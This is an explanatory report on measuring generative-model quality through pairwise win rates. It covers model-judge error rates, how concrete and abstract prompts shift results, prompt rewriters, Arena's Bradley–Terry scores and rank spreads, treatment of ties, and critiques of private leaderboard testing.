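Sharing the error rates made the judge's mistake much worse and produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true lead. On mathematics, the judge's *J* didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats a significant difference in *J* as a reason not to share error rates, but not the lack of one as proof that sharing is safe.

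These were right-or-wrong marks, but win rates have the same problem when a leaderboard adds new models. A judge that favours its own family, as both judges in the Lao test seemed to, will have different error rates for that family. In the Arena test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's estimated *q*₀ ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three model pairs. With fewer than 50 labels per pair, some of that variation is due to chance.

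All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If careless raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so equally often whichever model they prefer, the human win rate moves towards 50% and so does the PPI estimate. The estimate also includes any bias the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, and the effect of any criteria they were trained to apply.

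## How concrete and abstract prompts change the result

A concrete prompt describes things a viewer can check, such as a navy blue sofa. An abstract prompt gives an idea or a mood, such as loyalty, without specifying what to show. Suppose model B wins 50% of its comparisons on concrete prompts and 62.5% on abstract ones, as scored by a model judge. B may be better at abstract prompts, or the judge may make different mistakes on them. We can't tell which from the judge's verdicts alone.

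### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose people prefer B exactly half the time on both sets of prompts. The judge has *q*₁ = *q*₀ = 0.85 on concrete prompts, where *q*₁ is again its accuracy when people prefer B and *q*₀ its accuracy when they prefer A. On abstract prompts it has *q*₁ = 0.80 and *q*₀ = 0.55. The formula from the calibration example then gives these win rates for B:

concrete: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50%

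abstract: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 62.5%

On concrete prompts, the judge's mistakes cancel out, but on abstract prompts it misses 45% of A's wins and only 20% of B's. This could happen if B fills its pictures with familiar symbols, such as hearts and doves, and the judge picks such pictures more often than people do.

The first row of the table shows this example. In the second row, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are 0.85 on both sets of prompts. The third row uses the same error rates as the first. In the fourth row, *q*₁ and *q*₀ both fall from 0.85 on concrete prompts to 0.65 on abstract ones.

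| Situation | People, concrete | People, abstract | Judge, concrete | Judge, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge favours B on abstract prompts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| B is really better on abstract prompts | 50% | 67.9% | 50% | 62.5% |
| B is better on concrete prompts, and the judge favours B on abstract ones | 67.9% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Judge is less accurate on abstract prompts but favours neither model | 70% | 70% | 64% | 56% |

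The judge's figures alone don't distinguish the first two rows. In the third row, the judge's figures are identical even though the real difference is 18 points. In the fourth, B seems to do worse on abstract prompts only because the judge guesses more often on them, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

### How the mix moves a pooled percentage

Most studies report one percentage for all their prompts. If a share *w* of the comparisons use abstract prompts, then

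pooled rate = (1 − *w*) × concrete rate + *w* × abstract rate

In the first example, the judge's pooled rate for B is 51.3% when a tenth of the prompts are abstract and 61.3% when nine tenths are. The mix of prompts can also change which model wins. A model that wins 60% of comparisons on concrete prompts and 40% on abstract ones has a pooled rate of 56% if a fifth of the prompts are abstract, and 44% if four fifths are.

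Ties complicate the weighting, because a pooled decisive win rate weights each set by its number of decisive comparisons, not its number of prompts. Suppose that same model faces 100 prompts of each kind, with 60 ties on the concrete set and 10 on the abstract set. It wins 24 of 40 decisive comparisons (60%) on concrete prompts and 36 of 90 (40%) on abstract ones. Its pooled decisive rate is 60 out of 130, or 46%, whereas weighting the two sets equally would give 50%.

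Besides testing VISTA, Do and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare videos made from users' original prompts with videos made from simple rewrites that followed Google's prompt guide. Their two prompt sets differed in the number of scenes requested, not in how abstract the prompts were.

| Prompts | Rewrite wins | Ties | Rewrite loses | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scene | 19.0% | 69.0% | 12.0% | 53.5% |
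| Multiple scenes | 14.3% | 55.1% | 30.6% | 41.9% |

The rewrite's pooled win rate is above 50% only if fewer than about 30% of the prompts ask for multiple scenes. Judging by the percentages, each set probably had about 100 comparisons. With that many, the lead on single scenes could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two sets probably isn't.

Published prompt sets differ widely in their share of complex prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SCMAPR*, counted the "complex" prompts in three popular video benchmarks and built a fourth, T2V-Complexity, entirely from such prompts. Their ten kinds of complexity include abstract description, camera movement and complicated spatial arrangements. The last column of the table shows the overall win rate that a hypothetical model would have if it won 60% of comparisons on ordinary prompts and 45% on complex ones.

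| Prompt set | Share of complex prompts | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| VBench | 32.9% | 55.1% |
| EvalCrafter | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| T2V-CompBench | 69.4% | 49.6% |
| T2V-Complexity | 100% | 45.0% |

The model would beat its rival on two of the sets and lose on the other two, even though both models and the judge stayed the same.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to report separate video win rates for concrete and abstract prompts under both human and model judges. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), which presents a way to make video generators faster, uses two kinds of prompt, blinded human votes and a model judge, GPT-6 Astra. In the human votes, the new method received preference shares of 63.4% and 55.1% against two rivals. But the paper divides its prompts into action and live-action scenes, so its results don't show whether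 abstraction changes win rates.

The other evidence is partial. Most of it consists of scores instead of win rates, and some of it concerns images or 3D scenes.

### Images of abstract words

*ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators on 150 abstract Chinese words, including those for loyalty, freedom and excuse. Each prompt asked for an image that expressed the word and contained no written text, but didn't describe the word further. Each generator made three images per word, for a total of 2,700.

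A multimodal judge, Qwen3.6-27B, then answered a list of questions about each image. For loyalty, a question might be whether someone shows sustained support for another person rather than just standing nearby. The judge marked the condition in each question as absent, partly met or fully met, and a weighted average gave a score from 0 to 1. These are scores for single images, not win rates. The table shows three of the six word categories.

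| Generator | Physical and quantitative | Emotion and experience | Interpersonal communication | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.830 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.781 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 0.712 | 0.629 | 0.254 | 0.556 |
| GLM-Image | 0.724 | 0.536 | 0.305 | 0.531 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.325 | 0.232 | 0.061 | 0.170 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 0.379 | 0.137 | 0.020 | 0.155 |

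GPT-Image-2's lead over Qwen-Image-2.0 is 0.20 on physical words, such as "distance", and 0.58 on words about communication, such as "criticism". This looks like a real difference between the models that depends on the prompt. Communication is hard to draw because a picture has to show what someone is saying and why.

A pooled score for abstract prompts depends on which kinds of abstract prompts a study includes. GLM-Image scored higher than Qwen-Image-2.0 on physical and communication words, but lower on emotion words. Their overall scores were too close to rank the two models, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

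The study's weak point is the judge's accuracy. Three people scored 90 of the images using the same questions as the judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.362 with theirs, compared with an average of 0.622 between two people. The judge gave the same rating as a person 46% of the time, compared with 70% for two people. Wang and colleagues don't break the errors down by generator or category, so the judge may have exaggerated or understated GPT-Image-2's growing lead. The study also didn't test concrete words for comparison, so the low correlation can't be attributed to abstraction.

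Prompts can be sorted by imageability, people's ratings of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Among these 150 words, imageability correlated with the average score at only 0.215. The correlation was 0.285 for physical words and practically zero for emotion and communication words. One reason may be that all the words were abstract, so their imageability varied little. A set that also included words like "frog" might show a stronger correlation.

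Abstract prompts also leave more room for disagreement about what makes a good answer. In another test, a second judge, GLM-5V-Turbo, had to identify which of two similar words, such as "oath" and "promise", an image depicted. It was right most often for images from Qwen-Image, at 91%, although Qwen-Image had one of the lowest scores for expressing a word's meaning. It was right for 82% of images from GPT-Image-2, which had the highest score for meaning.

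GPT-Image-2 also tended to repeat itself. All three of its pictures for "marriage" used wedding rings and hearts. A pairwise comparison would not show this because the judge sees only one picture from each model. A generator that always uses the safest symbol could win many comparisons and still disappoint a designer who wants several ideas.

*Blending Concepts* (2026) tests a related skill, visual metaphor, on a larger scale, with 1,500 examples and 11 image generators. It also relies on scores from a multimodal judge.

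### The same goal at three levels of abstraction

Hou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *EchoLadder*, came closer to isolating abstraction by writing instructions at three levels of abstraction for each of three design goals. Their system uses GPT-4o to redesign rooms in virtual reality. For one goal, the instructions were to change the sofa to navy blue, to apply a nautical theme, and to evoke the tranquility of the ocean. Eighteen people looked at pictures of each room before and after the changes and rated the results from 1 to 5. The table gives average human scores for the full system's 3D scenes.

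| Question | Low abstraction | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the instruction | 4.32 | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| Preference | 3.94 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Reasonableness | 3.92 | 3.12 | 3.60 |
| Inspiration | 3.40 | 3.68 | 4.32 |

People rated the medium level of abstraction lowest on three of the four questions. The most abstract instructions scored highest for inspiration, well above the most concrete ones.

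The raters' comments suggest that their standards changed too. They might criticize a room for one unnecessary object when the instruction was moderately abstract, but they forgave extra objects when it was highly abstract and the atmosphere was right. The difference in scores therefore reflects both the rooms and the leniency of the raters, who can be as inconsistent across kinds of prompt as a model judge.

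A direct comparison would reduce this problem, because the same leniency would apply to both outputs. But these results come from one system, so they can't show whether abstraction helps one generator more than another. Each level also had only three instructions, and a different nautical instruction might have changed the medium scores. The significance tests don't account for that uncertainty. They also appear to treat about 50 cases from 18 people as independent, even when several come from the same person.

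### Making a prompt more concrete

A prompt rewriter adds visible detail to a prompt before the generator runs, so the prompt's concreteness can vary while the user's request stays the same.

In *VideoGen Model 1*, Grossman and Koenig (2026) tested three versions of each of 30 video prompts. The original prompts averaged 15 words. The second version arranged the same request into the fields the generator expects. The third also added details of setting, action, camera movement and sound, and averaged 237 words. The same generator, with the same random seed, made one clip of about five seconds from each version.

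Two model judges scored every clip from 1 to 10 against the original prompt, without access to the rewritten one. VA-Judger was trained on human preferences about video with sound, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose model. The table shows the average change in overall score.

| Change | VA-Judger | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, compared with the original | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| Added detail, compared with formatting | +0.63 | +0.15 |
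| Formatting and added detail together | +0.70 | +0.47 |

Both judges scored the fully expanded prompts higher than the originals. Added detail accounted for 90% of the gain in VA-Judger's scores, while formatting accounted for about two thirds of the gain in Gemini's. The 95% interval for the gain from added detail was 0.11 to 1.15 with VA-Judger and −0.03 to 0.35 with Gemini. These intervals overlap, so the disagreement may partly be due to chance.

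The added detail improved scores from both judges most clearly for how well the clip matched the request, by 0.97 points with VA-Judger and 0.50 with Gemini. Scores for visual quality barely changed. VA-Judger's sound score also rose by a full point, but 22 of the expanded prompts asked for background music, compared with one of the formatted prompts, so the music may explain the increase.

Grossman and Koenig, VideoGen's chief technology officer and chief executive, ran this small pilot on their company's own generator. They used no human raters, so the study can't show which judge was closer to people's views. The gains can't be converted into win rates, because an average gain of 0.15 could come from a slight improvement on nearly every prompt or a large one on a few.

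Yang and colleagues tested a more elaborate rewriter on a larger scale. It identifies what makes a prompt difficult, plans the rewrite, and checks that nothing from the original is missing. It raised the video generator Wan2.2's average automatic score from 82.95 to 85.69 on the complex prompts. The gain was slightly smaller, at 2.02 points, on VBench, where only a third of the prompts are complex.

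These scores are weak evidence of how well models handle abstract prompts, which make up only a tenth of T2V-Complexity. The six measures in the average cover qualities such as flicker, smooth motion and attractive frames, but not whether the video expresses the idea in the prompt.

Rewriting can also lose part of the request. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score the rewritten prompts without making videos from them. On text-only requests, WanPE-397B, a rewriter from Alibaba, scored 79.0 out of 100 for creative direction but 74.9 for faithfulness to the original. The rewriter by Yang and colleagues scored 49.2 for creative direction and 87.9 for faithfulness. The longest quarter of rewritten prompts scored 5 to 10 points lower for creative direction than the shortest quarter.

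Shao and colleagues also asked experts to rank the resulting videos from two generators, and these rankings had correlations of 0.81 to 1 with the text scores. The perfect correlations come from tasks with only three or four entries, where a perfect match is more likely by chance. For text-only requests, which had eleven entries, the correlations were 0.81 to 0.95.

Many commercial generators rewrite prompts automatically, so win rates on abstract prompts may partly reflect differences between the rewriters. Judges need to see the original prompt, because a video can match the rewritten one perfectly without showing what the user asked for.

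### What a second set of prompts can change

Two sets of prompts can produce different winners even when both contain the same kind of prompt. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (Lam, Li and Lyu, 2026) showed this with six generators of 3D indoor scenes. Each generator made one scene for each of 50 prompts, and all 300 scenes were kept fixed. Nineteen automatic evaluators then scored how well pictures of the scenes matched the prompts, so the results are scores rather than win rates.

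The researchers changed one setting at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the words placed around the prompt (one caption began with "a top-down view of"). For 18 of the 19 evaluators, at least one of these changes put a different generator first. In one case, the generator Scenethesis led Reason-3D by 1.5 points at a camera angle of 15 degrees and trailed it by 1.4 points at 90 degrees.

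Lam and colleagues searched 110,295 contrasts between generators, so some reversals would appear by chance. None was statistically confirmed after correction for the size of the search, but the settings may still have real effects on the ranking. The researchers estimate that a planned test of the most promising reversals would need about 75 to 100 prompts for each one.

They repeated the test with 50 new prompts, drawn from the same sources in the same proportions. This time all 19 evaluators changed their winner under at least one setting. Even at the default settings, three of the 19 chose a different winner than they had on the first set.

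The new prompts serve as a control. If the winner can change between two similar sets of prompts, then a different winner on a concrete set and an abstract set is weak evidence that abstraction was the cause.

In a study of whether the scores reflected differences people notice, twenty people compared 25 pairs of pictures that showed the same scene from different camera angles. They had no clear preference on 14 of the pairs. One of the evaluators still gave these pairs score differences as large as those for rooms with scrambled furniture, which people recognised as worse 82% of the time.

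### A design that would separate the two effects

The missing study would use the same models on both sets of prompts and have people and model judges assess every pair of outputs. Let *H* be model B's win rate according to people and *J* its win rate according to the model judge. Then

real effect = *H*(abstract) − *H*(concrete)

judge effect = [*J*(abstract) − *H*(abstract)] − [*J*(concrete) − *H*(concrete)]

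The real effect and the judge effect add up to the difference between the judge's two win rates. Suppose the judge prefers B 50% of the time on concrete prompts and 62.5% on abstract ones. If people prefer B half the time on both sets, the real effect is zero and the judge effect is 12.5 points. If people prefer B 50% of the time on concrete prompts but 67.9% on abstract ones, the real effect is 17.9 points and the judge effect is −5.4, because the judge's errors move B's win rate on abstract prompts closer to 50%.

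Comparing two win rates takes more data than testing one. With one decisive comparison per prompt, detecting a real effect of 12.5 points with 90% power takes about 340 comparisons in each set, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 2,100. Detecting the judge effect in the worked example takes about 310 per set, because people and the judge assess the same pairs.

Each topic should appear in both a concrete and an abstract version, as in the instructions for EchoLadder. Otherwise the concrete set might contain more animals and the abstract set more people, and a model that draws animals well would seem good at concrete prompts. Several people should classify the prompts before anyone generates an output, since imageability ratings alone are a poor guide to difficulty. Splitting the topics at random into two halves would show how much the results vary between similar sets.

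The human study by Inbasekar and colleagues is a useful template for collecting votes, because it compared every pair of generators on every prompt and recorded whether the chosen video was slightly, clearly or much better. But the raters saw only a short summary of each prompt, and a summary can easily make an abstract request concrete. A new study should show human and model judges the full original prompt, and either turn off automatic prompt rewriting or save the rewritten text.

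Researchers should show every pair in both orders, with fixed settings, to at least two model judges from different companies. Several people should also judge each pair, and some should judge it again later, which would help separate carelessness from the differences in taste found among creative professionals. People may agree with each other less on abstract prompts, so researchers should compare each model judge's accuracy with the human agreement rate separately for concrete and abstract prompts.

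## What public voting leaderboards show

Public voting sites collect far more comparisons than any study described so far, but they don't balance the prompts or recruit a known group of raters. The best known is Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. By June 2026 its visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

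A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then picks a new pair of models at random, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Text, web development, images and video each have their own leaderboard, and scores on one can't be compared with scores on another.

### How the votes become scores

Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes on a leaderboard at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes this as a logistic regression in which each vote is a row with 1 for one model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for all the others.

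The fit has two adjustments. The first is reweighting, which LMArena introduced to treat models with fewer votes fairly. In the site's original paper, Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair, so a rarely shown pair counts as much as a common one. The weights affect the scores themselves because real models do better against some opponents than their scores predict. If one strength score per model predicted every match-up perfectly, the weights would affect only the precision of the scores.

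The second adjustment is style control, which adds features of the answers, such as their length and formatting, to the regression. It works like the correction that Remeli and Hardt applied to their model judges. Suppose model A leads model B by 40 rating points, and 30 of those come from voters' preference for A's longer answers. The style-controlled lead is 10 points, so A's predicted win rate falls from 55.7% to 51.4%. The lower figure estimates how often A would win if both models wrote in the same style, while the higher one predicts how often visitors will choose A's actual answers. As with AlpacaEval's length correction, some of the advantage that style control removes may come from better answers.

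### Reading a rank spread

Next to each model's rank, Arena prints a rank spread, the range of places the model could hold given everyone's confidence intervals. Arena defines its two ends as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The table shows the top of the text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The figures are from Arena, and the model names are from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家.

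| Model | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ±10 | 1516–1536 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ±5 | 1517–1527 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 1505–1517 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 1501–1513 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 1500–1508 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

No model's interval lies entirely above Carbon's, so Carbon could be first. The intervals for Argon and Muse Wonder both extend above 1516, so Carbon could also be third.

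Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon predicts a win rate of 50.6%. If the errors in the two scores are roughly independent, the interval for the lead runs from −7 to 15 points, or a win rate between 49% and 52%. Distinguishing a true win rate of 50.6% from an even 50% with direct comparisons would take about 79,000 decisive votes.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this counts too many models as tied. The spreads for Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both include third place, yet their confidence intervals don't overlap. The gap between them is 19 points, with an interval of about 7 to 31, so Carbon is probably better by this measure, though only slightly.

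According to IT之家, by 29 November Carbon had a score of 1527 and Argon 1520, and a new model, Gemini 4 Neon, had entered in third place at 1512 ±8. Under Arena's rule, Neon's arrival widens both leaders' rank spread to 1–4, although their scores had hardly changed. Only 26 points separated first from tenth, so the tenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, would be expected to win about 46% of its comparisons with Carbon.

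### Scores and ranks over time

A model's rank can fall while its score stays the same. OpenAI's highest-rated video model scored 1367 in Arena's table of 6 March 2026, 1368 in the table of 12 May, and 1367 in a later table, probably from early September. It ranked fourth in the first two tables and eleventh in the last, because higher-scoring models had been added. Its score stayed stable while its votes rose from about 19,000 to 50,000 and it faced many new opponents, which is good evidence that the voting gives repeatable results.

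New entries are less stable. IT之家 reported on 3 August that Qwen 3.8 Max had entered the text leaderboard in fifth place with a score of 1496. Five weeks later, IT之家 reported it in 22nd place at 1480. By late November its score had risen to 1484, but it had fallen to 26th. Chance may explain part of the early drop, because a model's debut is more likely to make the news if chance has raised its score. Early visitors may also have asked it different kinds of questions than later visitors did.

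Claude Fable 5.2 dropped by the same 16 points on the web development leaderboard. Its score was 1838 ±21 after 1,215 votes and 1822 ±15 after 2,159. The later score was within the earlier interval, and the model stayed in first place.

A model's vote total doesn't always grow over time. Between mid-November and the end of the month, Argon gained about 8,000 votes, while Carbon's total fell from 4,273 to 4,255. Arena must have removed some of Carbon's votes and collected few or no new ones, so Carbon's leading score remained one of the least precise among the top models.

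### How few votes can decide a place

In the mid-November table, Carbon would lose the lead if its score fell by 4 points, which would take a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in its win rate. If Carbon wins about half its comparisons, removing roughly 50 of its wins would be enough. Those wins are just over 1% of Carbon's votes and a tiny fraction of the millions on the site.

Third place was even closer at the end of the month, when Neon and Muse Wonder both had rounded scores of 1512. Neon had 5,611 votes, so removing about 16 wins would lower its score by one point and put it behind Muse Wonder.

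These calculations are based on the votes that matter most. Removing 50 of Carbon's votes at random would leave its score almost unchanged, because most of the missing wins and losses would cancel out. First place can depend on a few dozen people even when the fit is sound, and a small group could change the leader if it recognised a model's style and voted accordingly. Large gaps are much harder to close. Lowering Carbon to the level of a model 100 points behind would mean removing about 935 of its wins, if it started at a 50% win rate.

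### Three ways to treat a tie

Counting a tie as half a win pulls two models' scores together. Under the Elo system, the favourite loses points after a draw and the underdog gains them. Arena's main leaderboard also gives each model half the credit for a tie, but Arena offers a version without ties. The table compares the mid-November text scores from both versions.

| Model | Ties as half a win | Ties left out |
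|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ±10 | 1550 ±13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ±5 | 1547 ±7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 1519 ±5 |
| An older Anthropic model with 194,909 votes | 1322 ±3 | 1262 ±5 |

Leaving out ties spreads the win rates further apart. Carbon's expected win rate against the older model rises from 76% to 84%, but the top eight models keep the same order. The intervals also widen, so first place's lead over eighth is no clearer. Rankings change more further down, where many models have similar scores. One OpenAI model moves from 91st place to 81st.

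In the two tables, about 23% of Carbon's votes were ties, compared with 32% for the older model. Newer models may make it easier for visitors to pick a winner, but changes in the prompts or the voting page could also explain the difference.

A third option is to treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. The Rao–Kupper model, which Zhang and colleagues used to rank video generators, does this. In the Davidson model, another common choice, two models with strengths *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ have these probabilities:

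P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ + ν√(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ + ν√(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. When ν is zero, ties never happen and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. The ratio of wins to losses is always *p*ᵢ to *p*ⱼ, so the decisive win rate depends only on the strengths. Under Rao–Kupper, that ratio also depends on its tie parameter.

Both models assume that ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. Tang and colleagues questioned whether ties reflect strength at all. They used 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. They went through each set in order, predicting each vote from the current ratings and then updating the ratings with the result. They tested four rating systems this way, with and without updating the ratings after ties.

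Ignoring draws improved the predictions, even though the votes being predicted still included draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

The gains are small in absolute terms. On the search votes, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Tang and colleagues also updated the ratings vote by vote, whereas Arena fits all the votes together. Their results support publishing a ranking without ties alongside the main one, but are too weak to show that counting ties as half a win seriously distorts the order.

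The other evidence is that draws were about as common between closely matched models as between unequal ones. Draws were slightly rarer, by a factor of 0.89 to 0.96, only among the 10% of votes with the largest rating gaps. But the Davidson model predicts something similar if, for example, equal models tie 30% of the time.

| Rating gap | Predicted ties | Compared with equal models |
|---|---|---|
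| 0 | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| 100 points | 29.2% | 0.97 |
| 200 points | 26.8% | 0.89 |
| 400 points | 19.8% | 0.66 |

A standard model of ties would produce a nearly flat pattern unless many pairs of models were several hundred points apart. The link between draws and the kind of question is better evidence that ties depend on more than the models' strength. To test this link, GPT-4.1 rated the questions behind 3,000 votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were clearly more common only at a rating of 0, meaning the easiest or most objective questions. When both models answer a simple factual question correctly, a voter has little reason to prefer either answer, even if one model is much stronger. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws than average.

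### Two video leaderboards, two winners

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs another public leaderboard for video. As on Arena, visitors vote without knowing which model made each video. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, but visitors to Artificial Analysis choose between videos made in advance from the company's prompts. The two sites also have different voters.

In the spring of 2026, the same two text-to-video models led Arena and Artificial Analysis, but in a different order. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was first on Arena and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 second, with scores of 1457 ±9 and 1435 ±9 on 12 May. On Artificial Analysis, according to a list compiled by Reka at about the same time, HappyHorse had 1368 points and Seedance 1271. Scores can't be compared between the sites, but the win rates they predict can. The table includes xAI's video model on the assumption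 that both sites tested the same version.

| First model against second | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 against HappyHorse-1.0 | 53% | 36% |
| Seedance 2.0 against xAI's model | 64% | 56% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 against xAI's model | 61% | 69% |

The 17-point difference in the first row is much larger than Arena's sampling error. The Arena intervals for Seedance and HappyHorse don't overlap, so more votes on either site probably wouldn't have made the two sites' results agree.

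Several things could explain the disagreement. Artificial Analysis listed Seedance at 720p, which may not match the version on Arena. Sound may also matter, since both models can generate it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that HappyHorse led three of the four video categories on Artificial Analysis, so the result depended partly on the category. Prompts written by a company may also suit a different model than prompts typed by visitors.

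The sites also ranked the other models differently. The first eight models in Reka's list included none from Google or OpenAI, while those two companies held every place from third to seventh on Arena. Earlier in the year, Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* counted five Chinese models in the Artificial Analysis top ten on 15 February. Arena had one in its top ten on 6 March. Some of these differences arise because each site lists models that the other doesn't, so a country's or company's share of the top ten depends partly on which models the site has added.

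The newest detailed video table from Arena lists 48 models, with two from Google in front.

| Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1515 ±15 | 1,777 | 1–5 |
| Google | 1511 ±10 | 21,934 | 1–5 |
| Alibaba | 1494 ±19 | 1,167 | 1–7 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1494 ±17 | 1,290 | 1–7 |
| SpaceXAI | 1491 ±19 | 1,195 | 1–7 |
| ByteDance | 1482 ±12 | 4,066 | 3–9 |
| ByteDance | 1479 ±8 | 52,864 | 3–9 |

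The table is undated, but the Alibaba model in third place is probably Wan 3.0, which entered the top three in early September. By mid-November Wan 3.0 had dropped to eighth, just outside its earlier rank spread. A rank spread doesn't account for models added to the leaderboard later.

*Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a November ranking, based on votes on Artificial Analysis, with at least one open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in the top three. In the Arena table, the highest-ranked model without a proprietary licence was MiniMax's, in eighth place. The rankings were two months apart, which could account for some of the difference.

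### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of Arena. It examines about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions under code names and publish only the score they liked best. The paper counts 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

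Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength, even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has an interval of ±10 points. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. In the mid-November text table, 10 points separated eighth place from third. With three versions, the limit that Singh and colleagues suggest as an example, the highest score would be about 4 points too high on average.

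The real effect could be smaller. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference, and trying several versions is an ordinary way to improve a product. New votes after the release also reduce the effect of early luck. If the first 4,000 votes overstate a model's score by 10 points and it then receives 20,000 new ones, the combined score is less than 2 points too high.

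Singh and colleagues warn that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not match the one available to customers. If it doesn't, new votes on the leaderboard version don't measure the released model. The example ranking that LMArena published with its code, for instance, includes a version of Llama 4 Maverick labelled "experimental".

Companies can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. The imbalance between individual models is smaller. If the other 119 models were proprietary, each received about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for each open-weight model and 0.22% for each fully open-source one. But a company with many proprietary models can combine the data from all of them.

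To test whether this data helps, the researchers trained models on different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a fixed test whose prompts resemble those on Arena, so the result shows that training on one site's prompts can greatly improve results on similar prompts, but not how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard. The gain could matter to people who ask such questions, but it is little evidence of improvement in other uses.

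The study also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open. A retired model keeps a score based on old opponents and prompts. Bradley–Terry treats the gap between two models as fixed, so if visitors' prompts change, the retired model's score may no longer show how well it would do.

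Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena also has a commercial interest. Constantin reports that Arena's paid evaluation service, whose customers include the AI labs Arena ranks, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

Arena defends private testing in its FAQ, arguing that AI companies test many versions in private anyway and that doing so on Arena lets the public influence which ones they release. According to the FAQ, the number of versions varies with each company's needs, and a model's score appears on the leaderboard only if the model meets both Arena's requirements and the company's criteria for release. Companies can therefore still keep weak results private, the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. Publishing the number of versions tested would at least let readers estimate how much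 of the winning score might be due to luck.

### What self-selected votes can measure

Arena's visitors decide whether to vote and what to ask, so the scores measure the preferences of those who vote, on the questions they ask. Collecting more votes does not make these voters representative of all AI users, and the confidence interval does not include this source of error.

The mix of prompts alone can change a model's rating by more than the sampling error. Suppose a model wins 56% of its comparisons on coding questions and 48% on everything else. Its overall win rate is 51.2% if coding makes up 40% of the prompts, and 52.8% if coding makes up 60%. That difference is worth 11 rating points, more than twice the ±5 printed beside Argon's score.

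A model's rank on Arena can vary considerably between tasks. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for text and fourth for web development, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth for text and first for web development. The Claude model ran at different settings on the two leaderboards, but the text ranking would still have been a poor guide to choosing a model for building websites.

Votes are also a weak test of accuracy. A visitor who asks a medical question may not know which of two answers is right, and may choose the clearer or more confident one. Style control can adjust for length and formatting, but voters can still be persuaded by a wrong answer. For questions with known answers, checking the models' responses against those answers is a better test of accuracy.

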